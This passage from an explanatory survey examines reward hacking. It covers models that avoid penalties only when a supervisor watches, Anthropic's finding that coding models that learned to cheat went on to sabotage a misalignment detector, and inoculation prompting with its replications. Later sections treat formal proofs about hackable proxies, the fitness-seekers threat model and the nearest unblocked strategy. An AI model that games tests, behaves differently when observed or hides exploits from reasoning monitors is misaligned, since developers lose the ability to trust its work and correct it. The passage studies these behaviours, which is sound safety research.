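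The 14-billion-parameter model is a clearer case, because it had experienced the penalty in training. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, so a model that crossed the tile every time could not have a hidden reward above 20. This one had a hidden reward of about 25, so it must have avoided the tile in some attempts. But its gap was about 15, so it still crossed the tile in nearly all the attempts without a supervisor. If these rounded figures are right, it had learned to avoid the tile mainly when the supervisor was present.

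Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether models fail only because they haven't been told the aim. On the boat race, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. The instruction helped, raising the model's hidden reward from −9 to 22, but that was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told the aim. GPT-5-mini, which also wasn't told the aim, began using the back-and-forth exploit late in one recorded attempt and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

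A model can also score well on a hidden measure by accident. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on the hidden measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the attempt ended, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

Several standard remedies failed for the trained models. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts did not change the result in Absent Supervisor. Instructions to explore unfamiliar areas delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, and a longer record of past moves did not help. A small bonus for varied output had no effect in the gridworlds where training had gone wrong, and a bonus ten times as large made the models produce nonsense.

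Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure caused by competence. An untrained game player moves almost at random and may stumble on a better route. A language model can read the grid and head directly for the nearest reward, so it rarely tries anything else. This explains the boat race well, since completing laps would have earned more visible reward than the exploit. It explains Absent Supervisor less well, because the shortcut there earns the most visible reward whenever the supervisor is away, and more exploration would only help a model discover this.

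### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to exploit programming tasks also behaves differently elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of some exploits, either through hints in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents that described them. They then trained it on real programming tasks of the kind used to train Claude, choosing tasks on which the exploits worked.

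The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also did worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, behaving in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting misaligned behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found such sabotage in 12% of attempts.

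They call the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that develops from training on something narrow. Further training on human preferences repaired the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation but not in programming work, so someone who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved.

### Permission to exploit the test

Developers seldom know every loophole in their tests, so they can't reliably close them all. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead changed the instructions, telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. This method, called inoculation prompting, lowered the final measures of misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of its attempts. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating produced the most misalignment.

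The usual explanation is that training reinforces an action together with the situation in which the model took it. A model that cheats when its instructions forbid it earns reward for disobeying. If the instructions allow cheating, the model may write the same program, but it earns reward for doing something permitted.

The argument can be illustrated with two hypothetical dispositions that training could strengthen. One follows instructions, so it cheats 90% of the time with permission and 5% of the time when cheating is forbidden. The other pursues the score regardless of instructions and cheats 90% of the time in both cases. Cheating despite a prohibition therefore favours the second disposition by 18 to 1. Cheating with permission is equally likely under both, so it favours neither. Training doesn't actually calculate such odds, and Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand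 why the method works.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues present the method in *Inoculation Prompting* as a way to improve what a model learns when better oversight is too expensive or impossible. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses it in training Claude as a backup safeguard in case some exploits escape detection.

The method's most obvious limit is that the cheating continues, so a company that wants working code still has to repair its tests. The remaining misalignment may also be harder to find. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which suggests that common fixes can hide misalignment instead of removing it, so that it appears only when the context contains particular cues. For instance, it might return if a later user's request resembled the training instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend the method as one of several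 defences.

Opinions also differ on how well the strategy will work with more capable systems. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi says the strategy sounds insane, but he thinks it is right and even applies to people. He expects that it would no longer fully work for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, though he presumes that the underlying problem would not fully carry over either.

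### Attempts to repeat the result

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They could not rerun it exactly without Anthropic's programming tasks and access to Claude's weights, so they used four open models and a set of programming problems they had made vulnerable to three exploits. Like the original researchers, they taught the models about the exploits through instructions or through about 70,000 invented documents.

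Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the results of six tests into one misalignment score. Among models that had learned the exploits from documents alone, the highest score was 12.8%, for Olmo, a 7-billion-parameter model. Olmo failed one test, on framing a colleague, 65% of the time, which accounted for about 85% of its score. A comparison model, trained in the same way but without working exploits, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the cheating may not explain the whole score. In another set-up, the misalignment score of the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell significantly after it learned to cheat.

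Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning can miss exploits. In some runs, the model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then submitted an exploit, so a monitor looking for plans to cheat would have found none. This happened more often when training penalized the model more heavily for departing from its starting behaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and hints. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks and let the models discover the exploits. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. They also cheated more on some tasks unlike those in training, though they tended to try one idea and give up if it failed. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, their scores stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

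The researchers then tried to cause misalignment by strictly forbidding the exploits. One version of the instructions called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The cheating rate dropped but soon rose again, and the models never mentioned the prohibition in the records the researchers read. Results on the misalignment tests hardly changed. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that strict prohibitions make wider misalignment worse, although Yudelson and Ivanov added the prohibition to a model that already cheated and trained it for only about 50 more steps.

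Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples instead of by reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models learned separate tricks from the varied tasks instead of a general character. They also admit that their training may have been too weak, and that nearly all their tasks involved software.

The invented documents are another possible cause. They present reward hacking as a single recognisable trait, which a model might associate with other bad behaviour described in its training data. Golechha and colleagues found some evidence for this in two of their four models, where training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise, and their model became misaligned only after it had learned to cheat. Training the same model on the same tasks,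 with and without the documents, could separate the two explanations.

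## What the cases share and where they differ

All the agents in these cases raised their scores while failing to do what their designers wanted, but the errors arose at different points in the process that turns the state of the world into a score. In the table, an exploit has a delayed payoff if an early step earns nothing until a later one succeeds. An agent can find such an exploit only if it plans ahead or was trained in a way that credits early steps for later rewards.

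| Case | What failed | Hidden or faked | Delayed payoff | Repair and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Scoring rule: points for targets, not progress | Neither | No | None reported |
| Delivery robot (thought experiment) | Observation: the robot aims its own camera | Hides people | A few seconds | Ceiling cameras and belief-based rewards work on paper |
| Road Runner agent | Evaluator: the Blocker misreads the screen | Neither | Yes | Corrected labels cut the death rate to a twentieth |
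| Box-pushing agent | Observation: a box blocks the camera | Hides the hole | Yes | MONA cut camera-blocking from 91.5% to 0% |
| Robot hand | Observation: the video shows no depth | Fakes a grasp | No | White lines showed depth; no success rate reported |
| NetHack agent | Observation: the display shows a false Oracle | Fakes the Oracle | Yes | Hallucinated success stopped counting; the agent still solved the task, but less often |
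| Avida programs | Observation: the test measures speed only in isolation | Hides speed | No | Random inputs helped; tracking lines of descent worked |
| Evolved radio | Scoring rule: points for any strong, steady signal | Fakes an oscillator | No | None reported |
| Coding models | Evaluator: the model can edit or special-case the tests | Fakes a working program | A few steps | Read-only tests and an option to stop helped some models |

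The game counted the boat's hits correctly, and the Blocker received the whole screen in Road Runner. Neither the boat nor the Road Runner agent hid or faked anything, so better sensors would not have helped, and neither would a search for agents that conceal what they do.

Long delays between an action and its reward matter in Road Runner, NetHack and the box-pushing grid. A method such as MONA, which stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, could weaken the incentive for these exploits. It would do little about the hovering hand, which earned reward at every step. Evolution produced the Avida and radio exploits without foresight.

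In every case, the agent could reach some behaviour that scored well but served the designers badly. Researchers have partly answered the mathematical question of whether designers can choose a proxy for which no such behaviour exists.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. For a policy π, let J₁(π) be its average total reward under one reward function and J₂(π) its average under another. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

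J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true objective are hackable if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score but makes the result worse under the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even when one is better, as long as it never scores the worse one higher.

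Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. The designers try two simpler rewards:

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy is unhackable because it leaves out only the kitchen, so a robot that cleans more rooms always scores at least as high as one that cleans fewer.

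Designers can also simplify a reward by ignoring differences in value. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This is safe, since any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and only 1 for the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than both combined.

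So far the robot has only eight policies, because it either cleans each room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the two-room proxy is no longer safe. Under one policy, the robot always cleans only the attic, so its true and proxy rewards are both 1. Under another, it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, so its true reward averages 1.5 but its proxy reward averages only 0.5.

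The main theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. Across all stochastic policies, which may choose at random among the actions in each state, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial function gives every policy the same average reward, and equivalent functions rank all policies in the same order.

The paper's abstract mentions only constant functions and leaves out the exception for equivalent ones. Doubling every reward, for instance, gives a different function that ranks policies the same way, and so does potential-based shaping. But the exception rarely helps someone looking for a simpler proxy, because an equivalent proxy must already rank every policy exactly as the true objective does.

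The theorem holds because a policy's average total reward is the sum of R(*s*, *a*) × F(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. F measures how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting less. If each policy is a point on a map, each reward function is a steady slope across it. For any two reward functions, unless one slope is flat or both run in the same direction, some step from any point inside the map goes up one slope and down the other.

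Skalse and colleagues prove that designers cannot escape the problem by considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that choose one action nearly all the time, because each restriction still leaves a continuous region of policies. A finite set is different, since a small change to one of its policies may produce a policy outside the set. For any finite set that contains at least two policies with different behaviour, and for any reward function, they prove that there is a second function that is unhackable with the first but neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

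### What the theorem leaves open

Real training falls somewhere between these cases. A neural network with a few million adjustable numbers can represent only a small fraction of the possible policies in an environment that has far more states than that. The theorem does not cover this set of policies if, as may happen, it is infinite but never includes all the policies close to any one of its members. Skalse and colleagues construct one infinite set of this kind that allows an unhackable pair and another that does not, but they do not fully explain when each happens.

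The definition also doesn't account for how much two policies differ in true reward or how likely training is to move from one to the other. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and no training run would make that move. Harmless pairs count too. An agent rewarded for washing dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, and would score badly for it. That makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but the agent is very unlikely to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

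A simple policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is more worrying. An agent may learn such a policy early in training, giving people a reason to trust the proxy. Further training may then raise the proxy score while lowering the true value. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work ignore differences in true reward below some threshold and weight each misranked pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

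They conclude that designers must limit the available policies, limit the optimization, or use methods that do not optimize a reward function. They would use a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then check the policy before anyone relies on it. This advice is sensible, but the theorem alone supports it only weakly, since a hackable proxy may work well in practice. They also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable with some care. METR's later results for coding models are a better reason for concern than the theorem, because they record what trained systems did.

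### Gaming, tampering and flawed environments

Researchers have tried to sort loopholes into types, partly because different types seem to need different repairs. In 2018 Jan Leike and others separated reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, from reward gaming, in which it gets an undeserved reward while leaving that process intact. Skalse and colleagues call this distinction "somewhat imprecise". If the state includes the condition of the sensors and the stored score, a reward function could in principle penalize every form of tampering. In that case, an agent that tampers is exploiting an omission in the reward function, as it does in gaming.

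Dharna and colleagues instead separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. They put the boat and the robot hand in the first group and the evolved radio in the second. The radio could equally belong in the first group, because Layzell's score rewarded amplification regardless of the signal's source.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify the mistakes in the reward itself, using road traffic as an example:

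- **Misweighting:** the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance, such as charging too little for the harsh acceleration that increases emissions.
- **Ontological:** the proxy captures the same idea with a different measure, such as average speed in place of average journey time.
- **Scope:** the proxy covers only part of the relevant area or period, such as motorways but not the side streets that fill up as a result.

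The delivery robot that avoids its own detector fits several of these types. It keeps information from reaching its reward function, which is tampering in the wide sense. But its camera works, and the engineers allowed the robot to turn it, so this could also count as gaming. The reward penalizes reports instead of close passes, which is an ontological mistake. It also covers only the part of the corridor that the camera faces, which is a scope problem. This differs from a city's choice of which roads to monitor, because the robot chooses its own blind area. Someone could just as well blame the environment for letting one motor control both the robot's view and its penalty.

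These descriptions are compatible, and each points to a different repair. The engineers could lock the camera in place, penalize the robot for the probability that someone is near, or monitor the whole corridor from the ceiling. Only the diagnosis of misweighting would mislead them, because it suggests a larger penalty, which fails if the robot can find an angle from which its camera detects almost nobody.

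Language models make the types even harder to separate, because their output can be both the work and the evidence about the work. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, which was meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One language model writes the puzzles, and another labels the skills each one requires. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that claimed simple, unrelated scripts needed skills such as tree traversal. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. Comments are a normal part of programming, so the first model changed nothing that was off limits, but it still gave its evaluator false information.

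### Whether capability makes matters worse

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy using networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

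One transition occurred in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone travels at 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If it stays on the slip road, its driver never arrives, but the other cars travel at 60 km/h and the average rises to 20 × 60/21, or about 57 km/h.

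Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most of the environments, even where hacking occurred, so checking the correlation would have given false reassurance. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. They report results for three such detectors on five tasks, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one.

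The researchers also varied measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalized jerky movement eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same proxy. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More accurate infection data had a similar but smaller effect in the COVID-19 simulation. These last two results fit the general pattern less well because the agents did not get better at earning the proxy reward.

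Some of the five failures also depend on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They failed only because the true reward included the political harm of acting before the public could see a reason. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Many people would prefer the larger networks' policies in both cases, so the stopped car is much better evidence of reward hacking than either.

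Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived to pass more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

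The Minecraft agent that earned rewards for items it had not really crafted, a trick known as ghost crafting, gives a different reason to think that capability can help. Under the rewards listed in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the agent earns 1 point for its first crafting table, real or fake, and nothing for a second. A fake table therefore saves some wood but earns no extra points.

An agent that never gets beyond the table loses nothing by faking it. An agent with a real table can go on to make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone, make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and then mine and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, which together are worth 16 points. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its games, so with a fake table it would have lost at least 13 points on average. This supports Dharna and colleagues' inference that an agent this capable would abandon the trick.

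Nobody seems to have observed an agent doing so, since the successful one never picked up the trick. The accounts of the agent that did learn it conflict. Dharna and colleagues say the researchers blamed ghost crafting for the agent's failure to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that an agent trained with reinforcement learning from the same general starting model got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, with a reward near 13, then got stuck because it was too unlikely to try smelting iron. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

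Dharna and colleagues warn that a more competent agent may find new exploits. Motif is an example, since its agent found the hallucination trick only after learning to survive and fight. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument about systems whose work is harder to judge. For example, a system rewarded for developing widely used software might design addictive interfaces or bias the feedback it collects.

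The evidence fits the idea that more capable agents get closer to the highest achievable proxy score. Whether this does harm depends on what earns that score. In Minecraft, real crafting eventually earns far more than the trick, and in the text version of the boat race, completing laps earned slightly more than stepping back and forth. In these cases, pursuing the proxy tends to push a capable agent toward what the designers intended. On the slip road, stopping the car earns the highest proxy score, so a more capable agent drives worse. Designers can't tell which kind of case they have by testing weak agents, because a weak agent may find neither the exploit nor the intended solution.

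### Avoiding harm or avoiding notice

Training that penalizes harm can only penalize harm that the evaluator detects, so researchers disagree about what a capable agent would learn from it.

Suppose an agent gets 100 chances to take a harmful shortcut. It gains 1 point each time it takes the shortcut and loses 10 points each time its evaluator catches it doing so. The evaluator sees 90 of the chances but not the other 10. An agent that never takes the shortcut scores 0, and one that always takes it scores 100 − 900 = −800. An agent that takes it only when the evaluator can't see scores 10, so training favours that policy over never taking the shortcut.

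Pessimists expect this result from almost any reward based on outward behaviour. They argue that an agent can't learn a rule without sometimes breaking it, and that no evaluator catches every violation. The penalties are therefore perfectly consistent with the rule "do no harm that anyone will detect" but only partly consistent with "do no harm". Developers could set traps by secretly monitoring tempting chances to misbehave, but an agent caught in one might only learn to recognise traps better.

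One objection is that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its mistakes systematically. If the evaluator in the example missed 10% of shortcuts at random, taking one would still lose points on average, and the agent couldn't learn when one would gain points. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on whether the agent can tell which violations will go unnoticed. The Road Runner agent found a place where violations went unnoticed by trial and error, without understanding its overseer.

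A reward could also depend on measurements of the agent's internal workings, which might show whether the agent is refraining from misbehaviour or hiding it. Training would then favour any agent that could misbehave while producing the right measurements, so it could again become hard to tell the two apart.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what such training might produce in advanced AI systems. A fitness-seeker is a system that aims at being selected, or at something that leads closely to selection, such as reward. It differs from a schemer, which seeks selection only as a means to some longer-term goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes three main kinds:

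| Kind of fitness-seeker | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high reward for the whole set of actions that are scored together |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | A high total of the rewards that follow its current action |
| Deployment influence seeker | Being the system that developers choose to use |

These aims can produce identical behaviour in training. For example, if a language model receives a single reward at the end of a task, every action leads to the same total, so the first two aims favour the same choices. They might favour different choices later. A system whose aim covers only its current action would find it much harder to carry out a long harmful plan. MONA would tend to favour that kind of system over one that seeks reward for the whole task, though it might produce neither.

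Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to expose reward-seekers. Developers would give a system real control over its training in an isolated setting and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A system that sought only its current reward should do so, even if it knew the developers would then refuse to use it, while one that sought to be used would not.

If developers respond to a test result by training until the test finds nothing, they may remove the systems that reveal their aims and keep those that conceal them. Similarly, the test in Avida deleted every visibly faster program and left the ones that looked slow. A company might have to choose between using a visibly misaligned system, training away the warning signs, and falling behind its competitors.

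The argument is speculative, and Redwood Research says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. A system might instead develop a mix of narrower drives that together earn a high reward. Permission to exploit the tests during training might also allow better motives to survive. An honest test works only if the system believes the offer. Redwood Research considers habits such as writing the expected answer to a faulty test less dangerous, and excludes them from its definition. Most of the exploits in the table could be such habits.

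Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people should not assume a trained agent aims at reward. In his view, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to an action, and the agent need not represent the reward or value it. A robot rewarded for delivering medicine might come to value deliveries, or acquire habits that usually result in them.

The delivery robot shows how these views could lead to different predictions. Suppose the hospital stops the robot's training, removes the penalty for detecting people, and tells the robot about the change. A robot that has only learned a habit of facing the wall will keep doing it. A robot that aims at a high score, and can understand the change, will turn its camera back to the path and save half a minute. Turner's argument casts doubt on the prediction that the robot would go on to seek out every other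 way of raising its score, but the exploit is still dangerous, because both robots endanger people while the original penalty is in force.

Experiments with language models give some support to each side. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained tended to try one exploit and give up if it failed, which looks more like a set of tricks than a general pursuit of reward. METR's investigators, however, thought that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how their scorer worked. This suggests that the agents were interested in the scoring process, at least during that task, but not whether they pursued a high score for its own sake or as part of completing the assignment.

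Turner's argument and the pessimistic one are also less opposed than they first appear. Training can favour undetected harm even if the agent never thinks about reward. If undetected violations occur during training and earn reward, the algorithm reinforces them whatever the agent is aiming at. Otherwise, any later harm depends on how the agent generalises from what it learned, which researchers can't yet predict reliably.

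### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers usually respond to an exploit by forbidding it. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the box-pushing robot, has explained why this often leads to another exploit much like the first. The agent adopted the forbidden behaviour because it scored well. Similar behaviours probably score nearly as well, and the new rule may not cover them. The agent then moves to the "nearest unblocked strategy".

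In several cases, closing one loophole left another open. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying in Road Runner, so the agent learned to die in the top right corner. After Ofria randomised the numbers in his test, the Avida programs began to perform their tasks only some of the time. If the hospital made its robot face the path, the robot could still follow a tall laundry trolley that blocked its view.

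Forbidding some of an agent's exploits can achieve little if the remaining ones still score higher than honest work. Suppose honest work scores 4 and an agent has five exploits that score 7.2, 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8. If the designers forbid the best one, the agent's score falls by only 0.1. If they forbid the best four, the last still scores 6.8, so the agent turns to honest work only after they forbid all five. The designers can't know in advance how many exploits there are.

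Programs that write code can exploit many loopholes. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical discoveries, uses a language model to write programs and another program to score them. One of its researchers, Alex Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that the exploits his team saw included programs altering their own inputs, returning complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones, and returning lists of identical entries. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the problem easier. A rule against any one of these exploits would not have prevented the others.

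The difficulty is smaller if a single change removes the advantage of many exploits at once. With ceiling cameras, the delivery robot would gain nothing by facing the wall, following a trolley or driving towards the sun, because none of these affects what the cameras record. Designers could also increase the reward for honest work so that fewer exploits score higher. In the calculation, raising the score for honest work from 4 to 7.3 would have the same effect as all five prohibitions.

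Another reply is that a system can learn the idea behind a set of prohibitions. Designers who forbid a model to edit tests, delete tests or write a program that recognises a test's inputs can treat these as three examples of cheating instead of three separate rules. A system that learned the general concept might avoid a fourth method that nobody listed. This is more plausible for language models than for the Atari agent, since their training data includes a great deal of human writing about what counts as cheating.

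Models may cheat even when they know what cheating is. Strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the simpler tasks in ImpossibleBench but had much less effect on the harder ones, and METR's request not to cheat had no effect on o3. These models apparently understood cheating well enough to respond to the word in some settings, so a lack of understanding is unlikely to explain all the failures.

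If designers put the learned concept into the score, agents can exploit its mistakes too. For example, the flaw detector that Hong and colleagues trained for image generators still sometimes preferred the flawed picture. Designers can make such mistakes harder to exploit by penalizing anything that looks unlike the examples the detector learned from. But this penalty also lowers the score of good solutions that nobody has seen before, such as AlphaGo's surprising move.
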